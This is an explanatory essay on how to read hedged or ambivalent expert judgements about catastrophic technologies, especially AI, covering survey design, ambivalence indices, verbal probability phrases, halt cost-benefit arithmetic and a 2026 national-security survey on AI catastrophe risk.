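# Interpreting expert ambivalence about catastrophic technologies

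## What expert ambivalence is and why it is hard to read

An expert is ambivalent about a dangerous technology when they see strong reasons both to continue a line of research and to stop it. Governments encounter this ambivalence when they ask scientists about work that could, at worst, kill very large numbers of people: work on nuclear weapons, on altered viruses and, most often in recent years, on artificial intelligence (AI). The scientists often hedge, and their hedges are hard to use because scientists in quite different states of mind use nearly the same words.

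An AI researcher might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent and oppose a halt to the research, then say a year later that the field should slow down. The researcher may have become more worried. A halt stops research with no set end, a pause stops it for a set time or until some condition is met, and a slowdown lets it continue at a lower pace, so the researcher may also oppose a halt as firmly as before. Their estimate may still be 5 percent if they now think that extra time would be useful or that rival companies would slow down too. Or they may simply have changed employer. The two statements are consistent with all of these explanations, and a minister would want to act differently on each.

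The researcher is invented, but real experts show the same pattern. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about their dangers, but that it had since become necessary. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and in the next sentence argued for slowing down. Classifying him as "for" or "against" restraint leaves out most of what he said.

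### Ambivalence and the states that resemble it

The psychologists Schneider and Schwarz (2017), in *Mixed feelings*, describe ambivalence as evaluating the same thing both positively and negatively at the same time. Their example is a pecan pie, which is attractive for its taste and off-putting for its calories. A graver, hypothetical case is a virologist whose laboratory alters a bird-flu virus to learn which mutations would let it spread between mammals. She is convinced that the work could give the world early warning of a pandemic, and equally convinced that an escape from the laboratory could start one.

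Uncertainty means not knowing which outcome will occur. The virologist may not know whether her altered strain would spread between humans, but she wouldn't have to feel torn about it if she thought the work worth doing either way. She could also be torn without being uncertain, because, as Schneider and Schwarz point out, a person can hold each of two conflicting evaluations with great confidence. Evidence usually reduces uncertainty, but it need not reduce ambivalence, and people who think hard about a conflict that matters to them sometimes end up more ambivalent than when they began.

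A plant pathologist who sees neither much promise nor much danger in the flu work is indifferent, meaning they have no strong evaluation of it. Asked for an opinion on a scale from "very bad" to "very good", the pathologist ticks the middle, but the ambivalent virologist may well do the same. Priester and Petty (1996) illustrate the problem with Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it. A "neutral" answer from him on an ordinary attitude scale would leave out nearly all of that.

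Ignorance is the lack of any basis for an answer. An uncertain expert can give a probability and some reasons for it, but a chemist who has never worked in a high-containment laboratory has no grounds for estimating how often viruses escape from one, and will give a number only because the form has a space for it. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, reports participants' complaint that the questionnaire let them tick "very low confidence" but had no box for "I don't know" or for a question outside their field.

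Experts can disagree without any of them being ambivalent. One virologist wants the flu work stopped, another wants it funded, and neither has any doubts. Experts can also agree with one another while all being hesitant. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international expert report, states that experts' views on how likely AI systems are to escape human control vary widely. That variation doesn't show whether any individual expert is ambivalent.

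The wording of the question and the expert's tact can also disguise any of these. Johansen and Rausand, in *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment* (2014), use the term linguistic ambiguity for a statement that people can reasonably interpret in more than one way. One virologist may take "halt the flu research" to mean closing the laboratories, while another takes it to mean starting no new experiments, so they may give opposite answers even if their views are identical. Schneider and Schwarz note that people sometimes exaggerate their ambivalence on controversial topics to keep up a good impression, and a scientist with colleagues on both sides has an obvious motive to do so.

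### Factual judgements and recommendations

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe is a factual judgement about what will happen. To recommend whether the research should stop, an adviser also needs a view on how far a halt would lower that probability, what the world would give up, and how to weigh the lower risk against that loss.

Researchers can agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about whether to halt the research. Suppose the risk is 5 percent if research continues everywhere and 4 percent if one country halts while its rivals continue. Two researchers who accept both figures may disagree about a national halt because one would accept decades of delayed medicine to reduce the risk by one percentage point and the other would not. A third who shares the 5 percent estimate may think a worldwide halt would reduce the risk to 1 percent, and favour a halt only if it is worldwide.

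Disagreements about what to do can also stem from disagreements about facts. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown with China. Much of their disagreement comes from an estimate of how long it will take to make very advanced AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than the United States' lead over China, and that a domestic slowdown therefore cannot be enough. A yes-or-no question about a pause would show that the two men disagree without revealing this estimate.

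Expertise in a technology carries more authority on questions of fact than on questions of value. In the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*, the risk researcher Mark Burgman argues that experts can help with estimates and predictions, but that advice on the best course of action "assumes the expert shares the same values and objectives as the decision makers". A virologist knows more than a minister about how viruses spread, but has no special authority on how many future lives a vaccine must save to justify a given risk to people alive now. The *International AI safety report 2026* keeps to this division. According to the Australian Government's page on the report, it sets out the scientific evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations.

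Questions of evidence and questions of value cannot be fully separated. Somebody has to decide what counts as a catastrophe before anyone can estimate its probability, and that decision involves values. Specialists also know things about halting a technology that ministers do not, such as whether inspectors could detect a hidden laboratory. Burgman's rule that experts should stick to evidence therefore seems a little strict. A specialist's recommendation is useful if the minister can see which parts of it rest on technical knowledge.

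### Probabilities, ranges, scales and averages

The researcher's 5 percent is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. The researcher regards the catastrophe as about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 5 red balls and 95 white ones. Nobody has counted past catastrophes to arrive at the figure. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon-Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science-Policy* also distinguishes experts' degrees of belief from curves fitted to historical data.

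An expert can estimate a quantity, such as the number of years until a technical milestone, by giving a range with a stated confidence: "between 2 and 15 years, and I am 90 percent sure." If the expert splits the remaining 10 percent evenly, there is a 5 percent chance of less than 2 years and a 5 percent chance of more than 15. Statisticians call cut-off points like these quantiles. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, from the European Food Safety Authority, describes a procedure that usually starts with a few quantiles and then fills in the probabilities between them. Given many such 90 percent ranges, one can check whether about nine in ten contained the true value.

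Experts sometimes give a range for a probability, such as "somewhere between 1 and 20 percent". For a single event, no outcome could show this range to be right or wrong. The range is better read as a sign that the expert is unsure what probability to give. It does not measure ambivalence, since an expert who is torn over whether to stop developing a technology may still be settled on a risk of 5 percent.

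An agree-disagree scale offers a statement, such as "This research should stop", and answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Whoever reports the results can summarise them with the mean, which is the sum of the answers divided by their number, or the median, which is the middle answer when they are put in order. If five researchers are instead asked for the chance of catastrophe and answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 12 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 6 percent. If the last answer were 82 percent, the median would still be 5 percent, but the mean would be 20 percent. A headline about what "the average researcher" believes can therefore depend on which summary the writer chose.

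Neither figure helps much in identifying ambivalence. A mean of 3 on the five-point scale could come from a hundred indifferent people, from a hundred people torn between positive and negative views, or from fifty who strongly agree and fifty who strongly disagree. The full list of answers would reveal the even split, but distinguishing indifferent people from torn ones requires separate questions about the good and the bad. Large surveys have the same problem. *Let's not be indifferent about robots* discusses a 2017 European survey in which more than 80,000 members of the public rated their views of robots on scales from negative to positive. The mean attitude was close to the midpoint, which is equally consistent with widespread indifference and with strong feelings in both directions.

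### Why catastrophic technologies are a hard case

Kahneman studied the failures of expert judgement and Klein its successes, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that experts' intuitions are reliable only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Fire commanders and neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasters do not. In Philip Tetlock's research, highly educated specialists predicted no better than untrained newspaper readers. An expert's confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, because it often comes from how consistent the information seems, even when the information is weak.

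Forecasts of an AI catastrophe fail both conditions. Nobody has seen one, so nobody has been able to learn its warning signs or find out that an estimate was wrong. Kahneman and Klein also describe "fractionated expertise." Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. An AI researcher may likewise know how to train a model but have little idea how a rival government would respond to a halt.

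Experts do get feedback on how fast AI is advancing, which is part of the question. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts of AI capabilities against 18 months of results. AI experts expected slower progress than occurred, but they did better than superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. This is a reason to listen to AI researchers on how fast the technology is moving. It is much weaker evidence that they can predict what a very capable system would do, because no such predictions have been scored.

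Risk specialists disagree about how worrying a lack of data is. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper on sea-level rise, treats scarce data and untested models as normal in work on nuclear accidents and volcanoes, where analysts have put numbers on expert uncertainty for over fifty years. It regards talk of "deep uncertainty" as an excuse for going back to unstructured discussion. Granger Morgan's *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) accepts that on some topics no expert has knowledge that could support a prediction, but it also finds words alone inadequate for expressing uncertainty. The two positions are compatible, because "5 percent" is a clearer statement than "unlikely" whether or not the person giving the figure knows anything about the subject.

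Experts' own interests can also make their views hard to read. People who understand a technology well enough to judge it have usually built their careers on it, and the University of Cambridge article lists what an expert stands to gain or lose among the influences on judgement. Experts do not always follow these interests. In July 2026, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, employees asked for restraint on the work that paid them. Nor do interests always favour speed. Amodei mentions the accusation that his company's support for regulation is "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend the rules to its own advantage. Polls of current employees would also miss critics who have left, such as Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he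 left the industry in September 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives".

The harm from too little caution or too much may be permanent. There is no second attempt after a catastrophe, and research continues while a minister waits for the experts to make up their minds. But delaying research can also harm people. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. An expert who takes both risks seriously is not necessarily confused.

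### Three ways of asking

A survey gives many experts the same fixed questionnaire, usually once, and its organisers report the distribution of answers. It reaches more people than the other methods, but nobody is there to ask respondents how they understood a question or why they hedged.

In structured expert elicitation, a small number of selected specialists follow a fixed protocol to give probabilities or ranges. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* defines it as a quantitative process for capturing experts' beliefs. Morgan warns in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science.

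*We're only in it for the knowledge?* describes the Delphi method as one of the first formal techniques of this kind. Experts answer an anonymous questionnaire in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They can revise their answers without losing face, but an expert who moves towards the group may have found a better argument or may only have noticed being outnumbered.

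## Working out what a mixed answer means

Suppose an AI researcher fills in a questionnaire. The researcher ticks 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 for the statement "Research on more capable AI should stop" and puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50 percent. At the bottom, the researcher writes, "There is a serious risk, but I'm uncertain about a halt."

The researcher's comment about "uncertainty" is less informative than it seems. Cooke (2024) points out in *Numbers* that, in ordinary language, the word can mean ambiguity, ambivalence, confusion, distrust, unpredictability or indecisiveness. An analyst will usually have to ask the researcher which meaning they intended.

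### Sources of a mixed answer and how to test for them

A hedged or contradictory answer usually has one or more of seven sources. The signs in the table are only clues to which ones apply.

| Source | Sign | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Wide uncertainty | The expert gives a wide range and can name evidence that would narrow it | "If you knew the risk was exactly 5 percent, would you know what to recommend?" |
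| Conflicting values | The expert gives strong reasons on both sides and stays torn when the facts are fixed | "With the risk fixed at 5 percent, what still pulls you each way?" |
| An unstated condition | "It depends", or support in one answer and opposition in another | "What would have to be true for you to say yes?" |
| An ambiguous question | Experts who explain their answers turn out to describe different policies | "What did you take 'stop' to mean?" |
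| No formed opinion | Few reasons, or none | "Do you have a view on this, or would you rather leave it blank?" |
| Social or career pressure | Answers differ between named and anonymous questionnaires | "Would you answer differently if nobody could trace it to you?" |
| Random response error | The expert contradicts an answer given minutes earlier and can't say why | The same question again, later in the session |

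The question about wording should come first, because the other follow-ups are of little use if the expert and the analyst have different policies in mind.

Uncertainty and conflicting values are the hardest pair to separate, because both lead people to say "I can't decide." An interviewer can separate them by asking the researcher to suppose that the risk is 5 percent and that a halt would cut it to 1 percent. If the researcher now has a clear recommendation, uncertainty was the obstacle. If the researcher still can't choose between the people the research might kill and the people it might cure, the problem is ambivalence. The interviewer needs to specify both figures, since someone can be sure of the risk and have no idea whether a halt would reduce it.

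A plain tick can hide a condition that a written "it depends" would reveal. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes work by David Gal and Derek Rucker on survey respondents who are frustrated that a questionnaire leaves out an issue they care about. These respondents may use their answers to other questions to express a view on that issue. If a form asks only about a national halt, a researcher who wants an international agreement might tick "agree" to register concern or "disagree" to protest against one country stopping alone.

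### What a midpoint hides

The researcher's 3 out of 5 could come from indifference or from ambivalence. A single scale from bad to good roughly records the difference between a person's positive and negative views, so two strong views that cancel out produce about the same rating as two weak ones. In *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence* (Riketta, 2000), students rated the same person on one likeability scale and on separate scales for good and bad. The difference between the separate ratings correlated at 0.82 with the likeability rating.

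The remedy is to ask about each side separately. Schneider and Schwarz suggest asking people to think about the positive aspects of something and rate how positive those aspects are, from "not at all" to "very", then do the same for the negative aspects. Earlier viewers had rated some photographs in a standard set used by psychologists as neutral on a single scale. When researchers asked for separate ratings, people reported positive and negative reactions to these pictures at the same time.

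The Griffin index, named after one of the psychologists who proposed it, combines the two ratings into one number. If P is the strength of the positive view and N the strength of the negative one,

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

The first part is the average strength of the two views. The second part is the size of the gap between them, so the index is high only when both views are strong and roughly equal. On a scale from 1 to 6, someone who rates both sides 6 scores 6 − 0 = 6. An indifferent person who rates both sides 1 scores 1 − 0 = 1. An enthusiast who rates the positive side 6 and the negative side 1 scores 3.5 − 5 = −1.5, lower than the indifferent person.

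If S is the stronger rating and W is the weaker one, the formula becomes (3W − S)/2. One more point on the weaker rating raises the score by 1.5, while one more point on the stronger rating lowers it by 0.5.

Riketta tested six such formulas by giving 100 German students four traits of a fictitious person, in mixtures ranging from all good to all bad. The Griffin index was highest for the even mixture, as it should be. It also had the highest correlation with the students' own reports of mixed feelings, at 0.62. Correlations in earlier studies had ranged from 0.21 to 0.52. A correlation of 0.62 means that the index accounts for only about 38 percent of the variation in how torn the students said they felt.

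Part of the gap may come from reasons people expect to exist but haven't yet come across. *Whence Univalent Ambivalence?* (Priester, Petty and Park, 2007) found support for this explanation of why people sometimes feel torn even when all their reasons are on one side. An AI researcher who can list only benefits may suspect that a security specialist would know of serious dangers. The index would class this researcher as an enthusiast, so it helps to also ask directly, "How torn do you feel about this?"

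Critics object more strongly to using the index to explain what people do. Locke and Braun (2009), in *Ambivalence versus Valence*, point out that it builds in several assumptions, such as equal weights for positive and negative views, which researchers rarely test separately. They also show that the index often measures something simpler than ambivalence. If most people in a sample like something, the weaker rating is nearly always the negative one, so a high score mainly means a person dislikes the thing more than others do.

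Locke and Braun's data from 286 American students show how misleading an ambivalence index can be. Students with a mainly positive view of exercise outnumbered those with a mainly negative view by 51 to 1, and students who scored higher on the index exercised less. For cheating, the negative side outnumbered the positive by 29 to 1, and higher scorers cheated more. The positive and negative ratings predicted behaviour better when entered separately, and combining them added nothing, so these results don't show that ambivalence discourages good behaviour and encourages bad. The index did better at predicting whether students felt conflicted. In *The Moderator Effect That Wasn't There*, Ullrich, Schermelleh-Engel and Böttcher (2008) used simulations and reanalyses to examine published claims that ambivalence weakens the influence of attitudes, and similarly concluded that the effect may be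 a statistical artefact.

The same mistake would be easy to make with AI researchers. If most of them like their field, a finding that "ambivalent" researchers favour a slowdown might only mean that worried researchers do. Analysts are safer publishing the two ratings side by side and using the index, if at all, to choose people for follow-up interviews.

### Why the same person gives different answers

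Even separate ratings record only what a person was thinking at the time. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, argue that most people don't have a finished opinion waiting for a pollster to collect it. They have a stock of "considerations", meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other, and the theory makes three assumptions about them:

- Most people have considerations on both sides of most issues.
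- People answer by averaging the considerations that are on their mind at that moment.
- Which considerations come to mind is partly chance, though recent thoughts have an advantage.

An answer is then something like a small random sample of a person's considerations. Suppose 80 percent of a researcher's considerations favour continuing and 20 percent favour stopping, and that only one comes to mind each time. The researcher will give the same answer on two occasions with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so there is a 32 percent chance that they will appear to have changed their mind when nothing has changed. If three considerations come to mind and the majority decides, the chance of the same answer on both occasions rises to about 81 percent. Someone whose considerations are evenly split will give the same answer twice only half the time. The theory predicts that answers will fluctuate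 around a stable average, and fluctuate most among people who are ambivalent.

Surveys had already found that people's answers fluctuate a lot. In January and again in June 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans about relations with Russia and about government services. Only 45 to 55 percent gave the same answer both times, and about 30 percent would have done so by chance.

To find out why, Zaller and Feldman used a May 1987 survey of 457 people, 360 of whom answered again a month later. The questions covered job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans. A random half of the respondents answered each question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half first said what came to mind about the question's main ideas, then answered it. *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), an earlier paper on these data, reports that about 40 percent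 of this second group gave reasons on both sides within one interview, and about two-thirds did across the two interviews.

The stability of people's answers roughly followed the predicted pattern. Among people who explained themselves after answering and whose reasons all supported the same side, 87 to 96 percent gave the same answer a month later, depending on the issue. Among those whose reasons were evenly balanced, 50 to 59 percent did, though these groups contained only 7 to 11 people each. Coders also disagreed about 10 to 15 percent of the cases that two of them classified, which makes the comparison less precise.

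In May, one respondent, a teacher, wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. Neither interview on its own contained any sign of conflict. Across respondents, the balance of reasons within a single interview hardly predicted whether someone's answer would change. An interviewer who hears one confident answer therefore can't rule out ambivalence.

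The theory failed one of its tests. Zaller and Feldman expected people who stopped to think first to give steadier answers, but they didn't, and the least politically aware among them gave less steady ones. The test was probably distorted, because only the people who answered straight away had an explicit way to say that they had no interest in the issue. Among the least aware, 38 percent of those who answered straight away gave no opinion, compared with 4 percent of those who stopped to think. This gap suggests that many people with no view will produce one if the form leaves them no alternative.

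Experts on dangerous technologies, unlike the American public, have thought about their subject for years. According to the theory, their answers should be steadier because more considerations will come to mind. They may lose that advantage on questions outside their specialism. The time between answers also matters, because an expert may have learned something over months or years.

A quick repeat is a better check for random error. *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* describes an online quiz about probability phrases with over 5,000 participants. Kucharski showed everyone one pair of phrases twice, at the start and end of the same set of questions, with the order of the pair reversed the second time. New information is unlikely to explain a contradiction between answers given so close together.

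Answers that differ between audiences are harder to interpret. Zaller and Feldman describe two 1986 polls of Black Americans, which found 37 percent and 23 percent approval of President Reagan. The second used Black interviewers, who said the study was about the attitudes of Black Americans. Respondents may have hidden their views in one of the polls, or the introduction may have brought different considerations to mind. Likewise, if AI researchers sound more worried on anonymous forms than on signed ones, career pressure is the obvious explanation, but the analyst should still ask whether the two forms led them to think about different things.

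### When "50 percent" means "I don't know"

The researcher's 50 percent may be the least informative of the three answers, though it looks the most precise. When surveys ask for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, a suspiciously large number of people often answer exactly 50. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) investigated this "blip" in two studies that compared ways of answering. It appeared when people had to supply their own number and vanished when they had a scale with the possible answers marked on it. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that, with the open format, some people write 50 to mean "fifty-fifty", as a way of saying they have no idea.

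Experts who write 50 percent to mean "no idea" can badly distort a panel's average. Suppose six experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1, 2, 5, 5, 8 and 9 percent. Their mean and median are both 5 percent. Four more experts have no idea and write 50. The mean of all ten is now 23 percent and the median is 8.5 percent, although the four added no information. The median changes less than the mean, but if more than half the panel writes 50 to mean "no idea", the median will be 50. These answers make the group look more alarmed than it is when most informed estimates are low, and calmer than it is when most are above 50.

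Deleting every 50 would be wrong, since some people mean it. *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) examined ways of redistributing the excess 50s among other values. That may improve the overall distribution, but it can't show what any one person believes. With a panel of twenty experts, it is simpler to ask each one whether they meant it. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. An interviewer could ask the AI researcher the same follow-up question, and then, "Do you think a catastrophe is as likely as a coin landing heads?" If the researcher replies that nobody could know, the analyst should record "don't know" and leave the 50 out of the average.

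These studies dealt mostly with ordinary people and personal risks, and the effect may be smaller among researchers who use probabilities at work. But AI researchers asked about extinction have even less to base a number on than people asked about their own health.

### "Possible", "serious risk" and other verbal hedges

Many experts would rather write "a serious risk" than give a number, but people can interpret such phrases very differently. Sherman Kent, who helped run the US Office of National Estimates, discovered this when his office described an attack as a "serious possibility". Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability* that Kent took the phrase to mean about 65 percent, while his colleagues on the board gave figures from 20 to 80 percent.

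An official definition of a probability phrase helps less than one might expect. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports containing phrases such as "very likely". Participants gave the lowest, best and highest probabilities they thought the writers meant. The researchers then measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one by dividing the part the two ranges shared by the whole span they covered. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5 to 20 percent, so an answer of 1 to 15 percent would share 10 points out of a span of 19, an overlap of 53 percent.

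The average overlap was 32 percent with words alone and 66 percent when the official range immediately followed the phrase in brackets. Putting the ranges in a linked table, or in a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made little difference. In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*) also found that numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone.

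"Possible" is especially hard to interpret. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), studies have found people using it or reading it to mean anything from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. The average is misleading because, as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports, readers tend to split into one group near zero and another near 50. Of the 19 phrases in Kucharski's quiz, "realistic possibility" had the most varied readings. British officials define it as a 40 to 50 percent chance.

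People sometimes use "possible" to describe the top of a range rather than to give a probability. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, found that people shown a range of outcomes tended to use the word for the largest, which was also unlikely. A virologist who says that an escaped virus could "possibly" kill ten million people may be describing the worst case she can imagine. A reader who takes this to mean a 42 percent chance of ten million deaths has badly misunderstood her.

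"Serious risk" has a similar double meaning, since "serious" can describe how likely the harm is or how bad it would be. An AI researcher could apply the phrase to a 1 percent chance of human extinction or to a 60 percent chance of a large cyberattack. The follow-up should therefore be "A serious risk of what, and how likely?" Experts often resist saying how likely. Fischhoff notes in *Issues in Science and Technology* that climate scientists have resisted even after readers took vague forecasts to express more confidence than the scientists had intended. Experts may accept a phrase with a range in brackets, such as "a serious risk of a large cyberattack (40 to 60 percent)", more readily than a bare number.

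## Writing questions that separate risk, values and conditions

An interviewer who hears "a serious risk" can ask the expert to explain, but someone surveying a thousand researchers can't, so the questionnaire needs to include the important follow-up questions.

Answering "Should this research be halted?" requires several judgments. An AI researcher has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is if the research continues and how likely it would be under a halt. They also have to judge what would be lost by halting and whether laboratories and governments would comply. Because the question doesn't specify how long the halt would last or what it would cover, they have to guess both.

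### A set of questions to use instead

A better questionnaire first describes one halt and one kind of catastrophe. A version for AI might begin: "A catastrophe means an event caused by AI that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. The halt means that, for five years from next January, nobody in the United States may train an AI model with more computing power than the largest existing model needed." These questions would follow, each with a "don't know" box:

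1. "If there is no halt, what is the probability of a catastrophe?"
2. "If there is a halt and everyone it covers obeys it, what is the probability of a catastrophe?"
3. "How likely is it that they would obey it for all five years? If they didn't, what would the probability of a catastrophe be?"
4. "Apart from any change in that probability, what would the world lose because of the halt?"
5. "What is the smallest reduction in the probability of a catastrophe that would justify those losses?"
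6. "Would you support this halt?"
7. "Would you answer question 6 differently if the halt lasted one year, or twenty? If it covered every country? If it covered only the most dangerous kinds of research?"
8. "What else would have to be true for you to change your answer?"

An expert could reasonably give very different probabilities for a catastrophe depending on how many deaths the definition requires. Ten million is a low threshold compared with the one the Forecasting Research Institute used in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, told Rodriguez and Harris in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024) that the tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least 10 percent of the world's population (roughly 800 million people) within five years.

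The date in a question matters too. In a later project, Karger and his colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views of AI. The worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics at 0.1 percent. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a broader set of bad outcomes, the worried group gave 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. A good part of their disagreement was therefore about when things would go wrong.

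A deadline can also make a halt look better than it is. A halt that only delays a catastrophe from 2048 to 2053 counts as a complete success on a question that stops at 2050. The first two questions are therefore worth repeating with a later date.

### When a halt is worth its cost

The answers can be checked against each other with some simple arithmetic. Let p1 be the probability of a catastrophe without the halt and p2 the probability with it. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and C the cost of the halt, in the same units. Without the halt, the expected loss is p1 × L. With the halt, it is p2 × L + C, because the world pays for the halt whether or not a catastrophe follows. The halt is worth having if

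p2 × L + C < p1 × L

which is the same as

(p1 − p2) × L > C

The left-hand side is the expected loss that the halt avoids. The units are arbitrary, so suppose that L is 100 and C is 2, meaning that the halt would do a fiftieth as much harm as a catastrophe. Here are four experts who all accept those two figures:

| Expert | Risk without halt (p1) | Risk with halt (p2) | Loss avoided | Cost (C) | Support the halt? |
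|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 4% | 1 | 2 | No |
| B | 5% | 1% | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| C | 50% | 49% | 1 | 2 | No |
| D | 3% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 2 | Yes |

Experts A and B agree about the danger and the stakes but make opposite recommendations. With a risk of 5 percent, the halt's benefits equal its harms if it lowers the risk to 3 percent. Expert C is far more frightened than expert D but opposes the halt. These positions are consistent because C thinks the halt would achieve almost nothing.

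Dividing both sides by L turns the rule into p1 − p2 > C/L. Question 5 asks for C/L directly, and all four of these experts would answer "2 percentage points". Most people will find answering it easier than quantifying the harm from a catastrophe.

Experts can make different recommendations about a halt solely because they disagree about whether everyone will obey it. Suppose the risk falls from 5 percent to 1 percent if everyone obeys, and stays at 5 percent otherwise. An expert who sees a 60 percent chance of obedience should expect a risk of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 percent, a reduction of 2.4 points. An expert who sees a 40 percent chance should expect a reduction of only 1.6 points. If both think the halt is worth having for a 2.4-point reduction but not for a 1.6-point one, they will make opposite recommendations.

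Under this rule, a person's risk threshold, the probability of catastrophe above which they would stop the research, depends on how much of the risk a halt would remove as well as on their values. If a halt removes a fraction f of the risk, the threshold is C/(f × L). With the same C and L as before, a halt that removes four-fifths of the risk is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 2.5 percent, while one that removes a fifth is worthwhile only above 10 percent. Someone who gives different thresholds in March and June may simply have had a different halt in mind each time.

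Some experts will reject the rule itself. It treats a 1 percent chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 1, but some experts may be willing to accept a larger certain loss to avoid a risk of human extinction. Others may think governments have no right to ban research, whatever the figures are. If an expert's answer to question 6 contradicts their other answers, the analyst should ask why before treating it as a mistake.

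The rule also doesn't measure how torn someone is. An expert who weighs a benefit of 2.1 against a harm of 2 and one who weighs 41 against 40 are both narrowly in favour, but the second has much stronger reasons on each side. Only separate ratings of benefit and harm would show this difference.

### Comparing people's estimates with their own limits

A 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked separately about risk and about how much of it is acceptable. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, report answers from 111 people who work in or around US national security, 87 percent of them current or former government employees. The institute recruited them through professional networks and personal recommendations, sent 350 invitations, and collected answers between 30 April and 15 July.

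One question asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Another asked about the respondent's limit, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues paraphrase it in two different ways instead of printing it. In their main account, it asks "how much catastrophic risk society should accept" in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. In their chart caption, it asks what level of risk would make pursuing that lead unacceptable. Someone who would tolerate a 4 percent risk but not a 5 percent risk would choose a range below 5 percent on the first version and a range starting at 5 percent on the second.

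Thirty-five percent of respondents set their limit below 1 percent, while 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher. Another 24 percent said they were too uncertain to name one.

Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. Of these, 45 percent put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16 percent put it in the same range and 39 percent put it lower. The survey's best-known result, that 61 percent placed the risk at or above the level they found acceptable, combines the first two groups.

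The 61 percent is 34 of the 56 people who answered both questions, or 31 percent of everyone who took the survey. Had the other 55 also answered both, the figure could have been anywhere from 31 to 80 percent. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), nevertheless attributes the view to "a majority of national security experts". A heading in the survey report's appendix also wrongly states that most experts put the risk above their threshold, when only 45 percent of the 56 did.

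The "same range" group is also hard to interpret. If one range runs from 1 to just under 5 percent, the group includes both a person who expects a 4 percent risk but would accept at most 2 percent, and a person who expects 2 percent and would accept up to 4. Asking for exact numbers, or asking "Is the risk above or below the most you would accept?", would have separated them.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who already see AI as an important policy issue. The project also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely.

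One strength of the design is that it compares each person's estimate with their own limit. Two group averages couldn't show how many people gave estimates above their limits. The results are good evidence that some experienced officials think the AI race is more dangerous than they would accept.

The 61 percent figure does not show that respondents want a halt. A respondent may put the risk at 10 percent, find anything over 1 percent unacceptable, and still expect a risk of 9.5 percent if the United States slowed down and China took the lead. The survey did not ask what the risk would be under a different policy. When it asked about the balance between speed and safety, 38 percent chose "balanced", 32 percent favoured safety and 29 percent favoured speed. Those answers are compatible with the 61 percent figure but could not have been predicted from it.

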